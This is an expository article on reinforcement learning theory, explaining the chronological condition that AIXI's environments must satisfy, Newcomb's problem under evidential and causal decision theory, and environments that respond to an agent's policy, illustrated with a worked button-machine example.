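# The Chronological Condition on Environments and Environments That Depend on the Agent's Policy

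## Agents, environments and Newcomb's problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its most general theory assumes very little about the agent's environment, but it does assume the chronological condition, meaning that what the agent has observed up to some moment does not depend on what it does afterwards. This condition is part of the definition of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments.

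The chronological condition seems reasonable because effects come after their causes. It goes with a further assumption that the environment responds only to what the agent has done. Several well-known puzzles in decision theory, the study of rational choice, violate this assumption. They include a predictor, a person or machine that forecasts what the agent will do, or would do, and acts on the forecast. Newcomb's problem is the standard example, and philosophers have argued about it since 1969.

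### The interaction cycle

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, divides time into steps. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history h_t is the record of all actions and percepts before step t, so h_1 is empty. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

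Two rules, the agent's policy π and the environment ν, generate everything that happens. The policy maps each possible history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. The environment maps each history and current action to a probability for each possible percept. The policy is defined even for the many histories that never occur.

Multiplying the environment's probabilities step by step gives ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t), the probability of a sequence of percepts when the actions a_1..a_t are supplied from outside. The double bar distinguishes this from an ordinary conditional probability such as P(e | a), which requires a joint distribution that also assigns a probability to the action a. An environment in Leike's sense takes actions as inputs and assigns probabilities only to percepts.

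An agent gets two presses on a machine with a red button and a green button. Red pays 1 with probability one half and otherwise pays 0. Green pays 1 if the previous press paid 1, and 0 otherwise, so it always pays 0 on the first press. The percept is the payment. In this environment ν(1, 1 || red, green) = 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, while ν(1, 1 || red, red) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

An agent that presses red twice has an expected total reward of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. An optimal policy is to press red, then green if the first press gave a reward and red again if it did not. The first press still has an expected reward of 1/2. The second has an expected reward of 1 in half of the cases and 1/2 in the other half, which averages 3/4, so the expected total is 1.25.

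An agent in this theory maximises its expected total reward, which is the sum of the rewards over all steps, averaged over the possible histories weighted by their probability under π and ν together. For an agent that acts forever, the sum may be infinite, so theorists either discount later rewards or, as with the machine, give the agent a finite lifetime of m steps.

A computer program used as an environment may stop, or run on without printing another symbol. Suppose the machine jams with probability 1/10 after the first press and then returns no percept. The probabilities of the possible second percepts then add up to 0.9. A probability assignment whose total may fall short of one in this way is called a semimeasure. Formally, it gives the empty sequence a value of at most 1, and gives every sequence at least as much as all its one-symbol continuations together. If equality holds everywhere,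 it is an ordinary probability measure. No general procedure can separate the programs that run forever from those that stop, so a theorist who wants to treat every program as a possible environment must allow semimeasures.

Leike calls the set-up dualistic because agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add that the environment in such a model has no information about the agent beyond its actions. This is accurate for a chess program but much less so for a robot or a person, whose source code or brain is part of the same world, where others can inspect it.

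### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier a reliable predictor forecast the choice. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. If it expected two-boxing, it left the box empty. The agent knows all this. These are the payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*:

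| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. But a reliable predictor makes the top left and bottom right cells far more probable than the other two, and judged by those probabilities, one-boxing seems to be the way to get $1 million.

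Newcomb's problem doesn't require boxes. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* describes a version in which a psychologist stops someone in the street and offers them a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into that person's bank account if he expected them to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected them to accept it. He has correctly predicted the choices of all but one of the two hundred people he has tested.

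### Evidence and causes

Everitt and colleagues reduce problems like this to three variables: one action a, one percept e with a utility u(e), and a hidden state s. The hidden state is a fact the agent cannot see, and it may influence both the action and the percept. In Newcomb's problem it is the content of the opaque box. The joint probability of the three then factors as

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

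The middle factor is needed even though money in a closed box does not influence the choice, because the content of the box and the choice have a common origin in whatever the predictor studied beforehand, such as a brain or a program. The model combines that origin and the content of the box into the single variable s.

The choice would be routine for a dualistic agent, which would have a distribution P_a over percepts for each action a and would take the action with the highest average utility. Here the two main schools of decision theory disagree about what P_a should be.

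An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by the outcome to be expected given the news that it takes that action. It uses the ordinary conditional probability:

P(e | a) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s | a).

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what the action would bring about, and leaves its beliefs about facts it cannot affect unchanged:

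P(e | do(a)) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s).

The "do" stands for an intervention. The agent treats the action as set from outside and deletes the factor P(a | s), which describes how the action normally comes about. The other factors stay the same, so the action has its usual effects but carries no information about its causes.

The two formulas differ only in that the evidential one uses P(s | a) where the causal one uses P(s). A causal theorist can argue for P(s) on the grounds that an action under an agent's direct control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action does not affect. An evidential theorist can reply that if an action is more likely under some hidden states than under others, taking it is evidence about which state obtains, regardless of the causal links. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the general formula with P_a is incomplete in such cases,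 because it leaves open whether the agent should act on evidence or on causes.

### The calculation

Let the predictor's error be 0.01, and let the agent begin with a probability of one half that the opaque box is full. Everitt and colleagues express the error through the action: an agent in front of a full box one-boxes with probability 0.99, and an agent in front of an empty box two-boxes with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule,

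P(full | one-box) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99,

and in the same way P(full | two-box) = 0.01. Under CDT the probability of a full box stays at 0.5 for both actions. With utility equal to dollars, the expected values are these:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

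So the evidential agent one-boxes and the causal agent two-boxes. (The worked example in the appendix to Everitt and colleagues' paper has 500,500 in the last cell. That is a slip in the addition, and their next example has the correct 501,000.)

Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing whatever probability p the agent initially assigns to the box being full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this calculation.

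For EDT the accuracy does matter, though surprisingly little of it is enough. Write ε for the error. One-boxing has the higher value as long as

(1 − ε) × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to 999,000 > 2,000,000 × ε, or ε < 0.4995. A predictor that errs 49.9% of the time is barely better than a coin, and an evidential agent will still give up a certain $1,000 because of it. The size of the stakes explains this. With an amount T in the transparent box and M in the opaque one, the condition becomes ε < 1/2 − T/(2M). If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the error would have to stay below 25%.

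In this model, the predictor's error can be arbitrarily small but not zero. With a perfect predictor and a full box, two-boxing would have probability zero, and an agent cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability.

### Which answer is right

Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

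The case for one-boxing rests mostly on results. People who one-box almost always leave with a million, and most who two-box leave with a thousand. If the only goal is money, it seems that a sound method of choice should put the agent in the richer group.

Two-boxers answer that this confuses choosing well with being offered better options. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to air travel, where people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. It also gives an argument from advice, in which a friend who helped to prepare the boxes knows what is inside and will signal which choice pays more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows in advance what a well-informed adviser would recommend, so it seems perverse to do the opposite just because no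 adviser is there.

EDT has problems too. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Cancer has a utility of −10 and smoking a utility of 1, and the chance of cancer is 80% among smokers and 20% among non-smokers. An evidential agent then values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it abstains, although abstaining does not prevent cancer. The arithmetic has the same form as in Newcomb's problem, but few people find the evidential answer attractive here. Comparing results favours EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in this one, so that comparison alone does not show which theory is better.

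How much this matters outside philosophy depends on how common such cases are. Everitt and colleagues call a problem Newcomb-like when the action is evidence about some state that it does not causally affect, and they think such problems are fairly ordinary. Employers judge in advance whether an employee will be trustworthy, and someone with access to an AI system's source code may predict its behaviour far more accurately than an employer can predict an employee's. The other party need not be trying to predict the action, as long as the two are correlated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose between confessing and staying silent, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does. A suspect who is 80% sure that a like-minded partner will choose as she does also faces a Newcomb-like problem, and according to EDT she should stay silent.

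The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conciliatory view that separates the act from the disposition behind it. A rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the predictor will detect it and fill the box. When the moment comes, one-boxing is still the wrong act by causal standards. A causal theorist can accept both claims, but they imply that the predictor rewards the agent's existing disposition, which the formulas for a single act leave out. Barnett similarly concludes that a decision theory has to take account of policies, because predictors base their own decisions on how an agent may act in a given scenario.

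The distinction between act and policy is easy to overlook in Newcomb's problem, because there is one choice and nothing to observe beforehand, so a policy that does not randomise is just a single action. The difference shows when there are two steps. Suppose the builder of the button machine has read the agent's program and rigged the first press so that red pays if and only if the program would press green after a blank. The policy that was best before, which presses red again after a blank, now gets nothing on the first press and earns 1/2 in total. A policy of pressing red first and then green, whatever the first press yields, earns 2. Both policies start by pressing red and differ only in what they would do after a blank, which the more successful agent never sees. The first payoff therefore depends on a press that is in neither the history nor the current action, which are the inputs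 to the rule ν. How should an agent describe its situation, and how should it choose, if the environment responds to its policy and not only to its actions?

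## The chronological condition and what AIXI needs it for

AIXI's planning relies on the chronological condition, which Hutter stated first as a rule about machines and then as a rule about probabilities.

### Two machines and two tapes

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private working tape that the other cannot access.

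In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. A reading head must stay behind the writing head on the same tape, so neither machine can read a symbol that the other has not yet written. Hutter calls machines that behave this way chronological.

An environment machine of this kind is a function from action sequences to percept sequences. Given a_1..a_t, it returns e_1..e_t. The tapes impose an order in time, so the machine computes e_1 from a_1 alone. The working tapes are also private, so the environment cannot inspect the agent's program.

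To allow for chance, Hutter replaces the single machine with a probability distribution over chronological machines. He says the distribution can represent either a truly random environment or a deterministic one when the agent does not know which machine it faces. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The probability ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) is the total probability of all machines that output e_1..e_t when given a_1..a_t.

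The machine with the red and green buttons fits this description. We can flip two fair coins before the first press, one to decide whether red pays on the first press and the other to decide whether it pays on the second. This gives four deterministic machines, each with probability 1/4. Two of them pay twice for "red, green", since only the first coin matters for that sequence, and one pays twice for "red, red". The probabilities are therefore 1/2 and 1/4, as before. The coins can be flipped before the agent acts because its presses don't affect how they land.

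### Equivalent forms of the condition

The same paper states the condition directly for probabilities: if one adds up the probabilities over the last percept, the result must not depend on the last action. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, make this part of the definition of an environment and take the name "chronological condition" from Hutter's 2005 book. In the notation used here, for all actions and percepts,

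sum over e_(t+1) of ν(e_1..e_(t+1) || a_1..a_(t+1)) = ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t).

The action a_(t+1) appears only on the left side of the condition. On the button machine, the probability that the first press of red pays is 1/2. If the next press is green, the two possible continuations have joint probabilities 1/2 and 0 with that first payout. If it is red, they have joint probabilities 1/4 and 1/4. Both pairs add up to 1/2, the probability of the first payout.

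Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, state the condition by comparing infinite action sequences instead. If two sequences agree up to step t, e_1..e_t must have the same probability under both. This is why one may write only a_1..a_t after the double bar.

The step-by-step product that defines ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) provides another form:

ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) = ν(e_1 | a_1) × ν(e_2 | h_2, a_2) × … × ν(e_t | h_t, a_t).

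Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a function satisfies the chronological condition exactly when it has such a representation.

For ordinary probability measures, these descriptions agree. Applying the summing-out equation repeatedly to a long sequence removes the last percept and the action just before it each time, until only e_1..e_t and a_1..a_t are left. The probability of e_1..e_t therefore doesn't depend on later actions. Conversely, for any fixed infinite action sequence, a probability measure must give e_1..e_t the same probability as all its one-step continuations together. If later actions make no difference, dropping them from both sides leaves the summing-out equation.

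The product form follows by division. Dividing ν(e_1..e_(t+1) || a_1..a_(t+1)) by ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) gives the probability of the next percept given the earlier percepts and the actions so far. By the summing-out equation, these quotients sum to one over the possible next percepts. Multiplying the quotients from successive steps cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the product form. Conversely, summing the product over the last percept reduces the last factor to one, so the result no longer depends on the last action.

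The condition prevents later actions from influencing earlier percepts but restricts little else. As Veness and colleagues note, the probability of the next percept can be an arbitrary function of the whole history. An environment may retain the full history, hide most of its state from the agent, or give a penalty for an action a thousand steps after the agent took it.

Semimeasures need a weaker version, because a program may stop. Suppose the button machine jams with probability 1/10 when the second press is green and never when it is red. After a first payment, the possible second percepts then have a total probability of 0.45 if the agent presses green and 0.5 if it presses red. The sum now does depend on the last action. Hutter noticed this in 2000, and the remedy is to replace the equation with an inequality:

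sum over e_(t+1) of ν(e_1..e_(t+1) || a_1..a_(t+1)) ≤ ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t).

The right-hand side still does not depend on a_(t+1). Hutter (2000) explains in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that every program that returns e_1..e_(t+1) must already have returned e_1..e_t after the first t actions. A program that hangs on a_(t+1) is counted in the sum on the right but not in the sum on the left. A later action can therefore affect whether the interaction continues, but not the probability of what has already happened.

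### Why ν(e || a) is not an ordinary conditional probability

If an agent reacts to what it sees, ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) differs from the probability of the percepts e_1..e_t given that the agent takes the actions a_1..a_t.

Take the best policy for the button machine, which presses red first, then green after a payment and red after a blank. Together the policy and the machine produce only three possible histories:

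| Press 1 | Payment 1 | Press 2 | Payment 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | green | 1 | 1/2 |
| red | 0 | red | 1 | 1/4 |
| red | 0 | red | 0 | 1/4 |

This agent presses green only after a payment, so if it pressed red and then green, the first press must have paid. The ordinary conditional probability of a first payment given those two presses is therefore 1. But ν(1 || red) is 1/2, whichever button comes next. For an agent that always presses red and then green, the ordinary conditional probability would also be 1/2. The ordinary conditional probability depends on both the machine and the agent's policy, while ν describes only the machine.

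Leike and Hutter warn that the usual name for functions like ν, "conditional semimeasures", is misleading for this reason. The function ν is not a joint distribution either. On the first press, red has two possible payments with probability 1/2 each, and green returns a blank with probability 1. These probabilities sum to 2, 1 for each button, whereas a joint distribution sums to at most 1.

A joint distribution requires a policy as well as an environment. It assigns each history the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter point out that any policy will do, including one that gives every action the same probability. The same environment can therefore yield many joint distributions, depending on the policy. An environment can be recovered from a joint distribution only where the relevant histories have positive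 probability. The table contains no history in which the agent presses green after a blank, so one cannot work out from it what the machine would do then.

The double bar is older than AIXI. Information theorists use it for causal conditioning, in which the probability of each symbol in one sequence depends on another sequence only up to the same moment. *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs* (2010) contrasts this with ordinary conditioning, which uses the whole other sequence at every step. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) credits the notation to Kramer and defines p(x_1..x_n || y_1..y_n) as the product of the factors p(x_i | x_1..x_(i−1), y_1..y_i). With percepts in place of x and actions in place of y, this is the product form of an environment.

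The details match too. *Non-Asymptotic Error Bounds for Causally Conditioned Directed Information Rates of Gaussian Sequences* (2025) dates Kramer's definition to 1998 and notes that it includes the current symbol of the conditioning sequence, while the variant that paper itself uses includes only earlier ones. Kramer kept the current symbol in *Information Networks with in-Block Memory* (2012). An environment needs it because a_t comes before e_t. A policy, which chooses a_t before seeing e_t, needs the version with only earlier symbols. The gambling paper has a chain rule that combines the two:

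p(x_1..x_n, y_1..y_n) = p(x_1..x_n || y_1..y_n) × p(y_1..y_n || x_1..x_(n−1)).

Applied to an agent, this is the probability of a history as the product of an environment and a policy.

The chronological condition also has a counterpart in information theory. *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information* (2010) lists, as a straightforward property of causal conditioning, that summing over the last x also removes the last y. Information theorists can prove this property because they build the causally conditioned distribution from a joint distribution. Hutter starts with the environment and has no joint distribution to build it from, so he has to require the property.

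AIXI theorists probably borrowed the double bar from this literature, but the papers do not document it. Hutter marked percepts with an underline in 2000, Veness and colleagues used a single bar in 2010, and Leike and Hutter used the double bar in 2015 without crediting anyone.

### A percept that copies a later action

For example, the chronological condition forbids a two-step environment in which all actions and percepts are 0 or 1 and the first percept always equals the second action, so e_1 = a_2.

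The probability that e_1 is 1 is then 1 if a_2 = 1 and 0 if a_2 = 0. Two action sequences with the same first action can therefore give the first percept different probabilities. Summing over e_2 does not remove this dependence on a_2, so no single number can serve as ν(e_1 | a_1), the first factor of the product. On Hutter's tapes, the environment would have to read a cell the agent has not yet written.

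This environment also violates the weaker inequality for semimeasures. The inequality requires ν(0 || a_1) to be at least 1, because a_2 = 0 makes e_1 = 0 certain, and ν(1 || a_1) to be at least 1, because a_2 = 1 makes e_1 = 1 certain. Their sum is then at least 2, but the values of ν(e_1 || a_1) over all first percepts e_1 may sum to at most 1.

A chronological environment may contain a good guess about a_2, but the guess can be wrong. In this example, e_1 equals a_2 by definition, whatever the agent does.

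### Planning with maxima and sums

An agent that knows its environment and lives for m steps can find its best action by working through all possible futures. For a lifetime of two steps, the value of the best plan is

max over a_1 of sum over e_1 of max over a_2 of sum over e_2 of (r_1 + r_2) × ν(e_1, e_2 || a_1, a_2),

where r_1 and r_2 are the rewards in the two percepts. A longer lifetime adds another maximum and another sum for each step. The agent takes the action that attains the outermost maximum, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation for the remaining steps with the actual history filled in. Computer scientists call this alternating procedure expectimax.

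Suppose the agent presses red first on the button machine. If the press pays, pressing green next contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the expected total, while pressing red again contributes 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/4, so green is better. If the press does not pay, pressing red again contributes 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 and pressing green contributes nothing, so red is better. Adding the two cases gives 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. If the agent presses green first, it certainly gets a blank, and the best it can do next is press red, for an expected total of 1/2. The agent therefore starts with red, and its expected total of 1.25 matches the value found earlier for the best policy.

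The order of the maxima and sums matters. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) compares this order to alternating moves in a game. If both maxima came first, the agent would have to choose both presses in advance, and the best value would be 1. If the sum over e_1 came before the maximum over a_1, the agent would choose its first press after seeing the reward from that press.

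The formula is equivalent to a recursion in which the value of a history is the maximum, over available actions, of the expected sum of the next reward and the value of the resulting longer history. Hutter points out that this is ordinary sequential decision theory with the complete history as the state, so no state occurs twice in the agent's lifetime.

Veness and colleagues note that the time needed for a direct calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two percepts, twenty steps give 4^20, or about a trillion, histories. To build a working agent, they sampled possible futures instead of going through all of them.

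Hutter also proves that the agent loses nothing by deciding step by step. A policy assigns an action a_2 to each possible e_1, and choosing the best a_2 separately for each e_1 and then adding up gives the same total as choosing the best whole assignment at once. His later paper *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends the result to every chronological semimeasure. So in a chronological environment, an agent whose goal stays the same gains nothing by committing to a policy in advance.

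Now apply the formula to the environment with e_1 = a_2. Let the agent receive a reward of 10 with the first percept if e_1 = 1, and a reward of 1 with the second percept if a_2 = 0. The first action makes no difference. An agent that ends with a_2 = 1 gets 10 in total, and one that ends with a_2 = 0 gets 1. There are four deterministic policies for the second action:

| Policy for the second action | Total probability of its histories | Value by the formula |
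|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Copy e_1 | 2 | 11 |
| Do the opposite of e_1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula selects the policy of copying e_1 and assigns it a value of 11, although no possible history has a total reward above 10. The copying policy is consistent with both e_1 = 0 and e_1 = 1. Each of the two resulting histories has probability 1 under the rule, and the formula adds their rewards as if both could happen.

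The policy that does the opposite of e_1 is consistent with neither value of e_1, but nothing prevents an agent from following it. After receiving e_1 = 1, the agent can still plan to choose a_2 = 0, which contradicts that percept. The formula values this plan at 0 because the environment assigns probability 0 to the resulting history. This value does not predict what would happen if the agent carried out the plan.

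The chronological condition rules out exactly this kind of failure. Take any deterministic policy in a chronological environment and add up the probabilities of all the percept sequences, with each action being the one the policy chooses after the percepts so far. Begin with the sum over the last percept. The last action depends only on earlier percepts, so the summing-out equation applies and removes both. Repeating this leaves a total of 1. (For a semimeasure, the total is at most 1.)

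The converse also holds. Suppose the total is 1 for every policy. Changing a policy's last action after one particular history, and nowhere else, cannot change the total, so the sum over the last percept after that history does not depend on the last action. The same argument works backwards through the earlier steps. So one can also read the chronological condition as requiring that every policy, including a contrary one, have a proper probability distribution over histories.

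### AIXI and its universal mixture

All this assumes that the agent knows the environment ν, but AIXI does not know it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes three agents. AIμ knows the true environment μ and follows the best policy for it. AIξ gives a positive weight to each environment in a class of possible ones and follows the best policy for their weighted sum ξ. AIXI is AIξ with a very large class of environments and weights that favour simple ones.

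The weighted sum is

ξ(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) = sum over ν of w_ν × ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t).

The class contains every chronological semimeasure that is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate the semimeasure's values from below but may not give a bound on the error. The weight w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment whose shortest description has 10 bits starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 20 bits.

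Hutter's original definition sets ξ(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) to the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that output e_1..e_t in response to a_1..a_t. This gives the same mixture up to a constant factor, because a random choice among deterministic programs can reproduce a random environment. AIXI is the agent that replaces ν with ξ in the planning formula.

The definition in terms of programs depends on when a program may read its input. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the universal machine that runs the programs reads actions only up to a_t before it produces e_t. This restriction is easy to miss in the usual one-line formula for AIXI, which gives a program the whole sequence a_1..a_m and collects the output e_1..e_m. If programs could read the whole sequence first, the class would include one that prints a_2 as the first percept. That program is very short, so it would have a large weight in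 ξ, and the first percept under ξ would also depend on a later action.

With this restriction, every environment in the class is chronological, and so is the mixture. Veness and colleagues prove this in one line for environments that never stop. They sum ξ over the last percept, exchange the two sums, and apply the summing-out equation to each ν separately. Each term then no longer depends on the last action, and neither does the weighted sum, because the weights w_ν do not depend on actions. For semimeasures, the same steps give an inequality.

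Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about the button machine, each with weight 1/2. On the fair machine, red pays half the time, as before. On the generous machine, red always pays. Green works the same way on both. Under the mixture, the first press of red pays with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. The probabilities of that payment followed by each of the two possible second outcomes are 5/8 and 1/8 if the agent presses red again, and 3/4 and 0 if it presses green. Both pairs add up to 3/4, so the second press doesn't change the probability of the first payment, and the agent can use the mixture in the planning formula like any other environment.

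Programs that stop complicate planning. Leike and Hutter compare the max-and-sum formula with the recursion and find that they can differ for semimeasures, because the formula counts only histories that last to the end. If the fair machine jams with probability 1/10 after the first press, whichever button was pressed, the formula gives the best policy a value of 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, since it drops the first payment whenever the machine jams. The recursion keeps that payment and gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.175. Leike and Hutter prefer the recursion, partly because it lets them construct a nearly optimal version of AIXI that a computer can approximate in the limit. AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way.

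Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the equivalence between the chronological condition and the product form fails if every function involved must be lower semicomputable (approximable from below). The one-step probabilities are quotients, and a quotient of two lower semicomputable functions need not be lower semicomputable. They don't have a clean counterexample, but if they are right, it matters whether one defines AIXI's hypotheses as whole functions ν(e || a) or builds them from the one-step predictions of a joint semimeasure.

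### What changes the weights

As the agent gains experience, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted its percepts well. After a history with percepts e_1..e_t and actions a_1..a_t, the new weight of ν is

w_ν × ν(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t) / ξ(e_1..e_t || a_1..a_t).

This is Bayes' rule with the environment's probability for the percepts as the likelihood. The mixture predicts the next percept by averaging the individual predictions using the new weights. For the deterministic programs in Hutter's definition, the update discards every program whose output no longer matches the percepts.

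In the example with two hypotheses, suppose the agent presses red and gets a payment. The fair machine gave this a probability of 1/2 and the generous machine gave it 1, so their weights become 1/3 and 2/3. If the agent presses red again, it expects a payment with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. Dividing the mixture's probability of two payments in a row, 5/8, by its probability of the first payment, 3/4, gives the same result.

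Pressing red a second time leaves the weights at 1/3 and 2/3, and only the payment that follows will change them. The agent's choice still matters for learning, because it determines which test the machine undergoes. If the agent had begun with green, both hypotheses would have predicted a blank with certainty, so the agent would have learned nothing from seeing one. But in AIXI an action is never itself evidence about which environment is the true one. Unlike ξ, a mixture over joint sequences of actions and percepts gives more weight to hypotheses that made the agent's own actions more likely, as Wyeth and Hutter note.

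This treatment of actions also makes it easier to prove that AIXI learns. Suppose the true environment μ is a computable probability measure. Veness and colleagues show that, for any fixed sequence of actions, the expected squared differences between the predictions of ξ and μ, summed over all steps, total at most K(μ) × ln 2. If the shortest description of μ has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693, however many steps the agent takes, so the differences must shrink towards zero. Hutter carries the proof over from the theory of predicting a sequence that the predictor cannot influence, and he describes the actions as "pure spectators" in it.

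The guarantee covers only the history that occurs. Hutter warns that predictions for actions the agent does not take may not converge, even though the planning formula uses them to compare alternatives. The guarantee therefore does not imply that AIXI will end up acting like an agent that knows μ.

The construction deliberately uses weights that do not depend on actions, but other mixtures can lack this property. In a footnote, Wyeth and Hutter discuss an alternative mixture from Hutter's 2005 book, written ξ_alt. They suggest that using it with the max-and-sum form of the value amounts to an attempt to update on actions that the agent merely intends to take. They add that ξ_alt fails the conditions for a chronological semimeasure, but they call this result unpublished and do not give the proof there. An agent whose probability for e_1 shifts with the a_2 it is considering would face a milder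 version of the two-step example, where the probabilities of the histories under a single policy can add up to more than one.

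## Which environments the condition rules out

The builder of the rigged button machine read the agent's program before deciding what the first press would pay. No single list of percept probabilities for each sequence of actions can describe this machine for every policy the agent might have. A policy-dependent environment is a map that assigns to each policy π an ordinary chronological environment ν_π, which is the one an agent with that policy faces. For the rigged machine, a first press of red pays under ν_π with probability 1 if π would press green after a blank, and with probability 0 otherwise.

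The reinforcement learning literature already has a very similar object, the Newcomblike decision process, which Bell, Linsefors and colleagues define in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. It extends the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward, by adding the policy as a further input. The definition uses states, but a complete history can serve as a state. It also covers actions that the policy never takes, so for a policy that always one-boxes, ν_π still specifies the reward for taking both boxes after the predictor has forecast one-boxing. If the predictor never errs, that reward is $1,001,000.

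In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider "extended" environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. Performing well usually requires attending to whatever the percepts depend on, so they argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

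### When a single environment is enough

Some policy-dependent environments appear to violate the assumptions behind AIXI but don't, because each could be replaced by a single chronological environment that matches its results under every policy. The test for this is a short derivation from the definitions, not a theorem from the literature.

When π interacts with ν_π, the probability of a history is

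π(a_1) × ν_π(e_1 | a_1) × … × π(a_t | h_t) × ν_π(e_t | h_t, a_t).

A chronological environment ν can replace the whole family if putting ν in place of ν_π leaves these probabilities unchanged for every policy π in the class under consideration. Each agent's expected reward then also stays the same. A policy π reaches h_t, a_t if the history h_t followed by the action a_t has positive probability when π interacts with ν_π. A replacement exists exactly when, for every h_t and a_t, the probabilities ν_π(e_t | h_t, a_t) are the same for all policies in the class that reach h_t, a_t.

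Suppose a replacement ν exists and π reaches h_t, a_t. Dividing the probability of h_t, a_t, e_t by the probability of h_t, a_t leaves ν_π(e_t | h_t, a_t) in the family and ν(e_t | h_t, a_t) in the replacement. The two must be equal. Since ν does not depend on π, ν_π(e_t | h_t, a_t) must be the same for every policy π that reaches h_t, a_t.

Conversely, suppose the probability of e_t given h_t and a_t is the same under every policy that reaches them. Let ν(e_t | h_t, a_t) be this common value, and choose any percept probabilities for the history-action pairs that no policy reaches. The product of these one-step probabilities is a chronological environment. Under every policy, it gives the original probabilities for the first percept, and therefore for the second action, the second percept and everything after.

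Deterministic policies that reach the same h_t, a_t have made the same choices up to that point. They can still differ in what they would do later and in what they would have done after percepts that did not occur. Randomised policies can also differ in how probable their past actions were. If a predictor responds to any of these differences, and its response affects a percept that several of the policies can receive after the same h_t, a_t, no single environment that meets the condition can describe the predictor for all of them.

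### Newcomb's problem, with and without a coin

The ordinary Newcomb's problem has two deterministic policies, one-boxing and two-boxing. Each action is taken by only one of them, so the payoff probabilities after an action can't differ between policies. With a predictor that errs 1% of the time, the replacement pays $1,000,000 for one-boxing with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. For two-boxing it pays $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 otherwise. The replacement behaves like a machine that fills the box after the agent has chosen. The predictor fills it earlier, but the agent sees the contents only after choosing, so the order makes no difference to any history.

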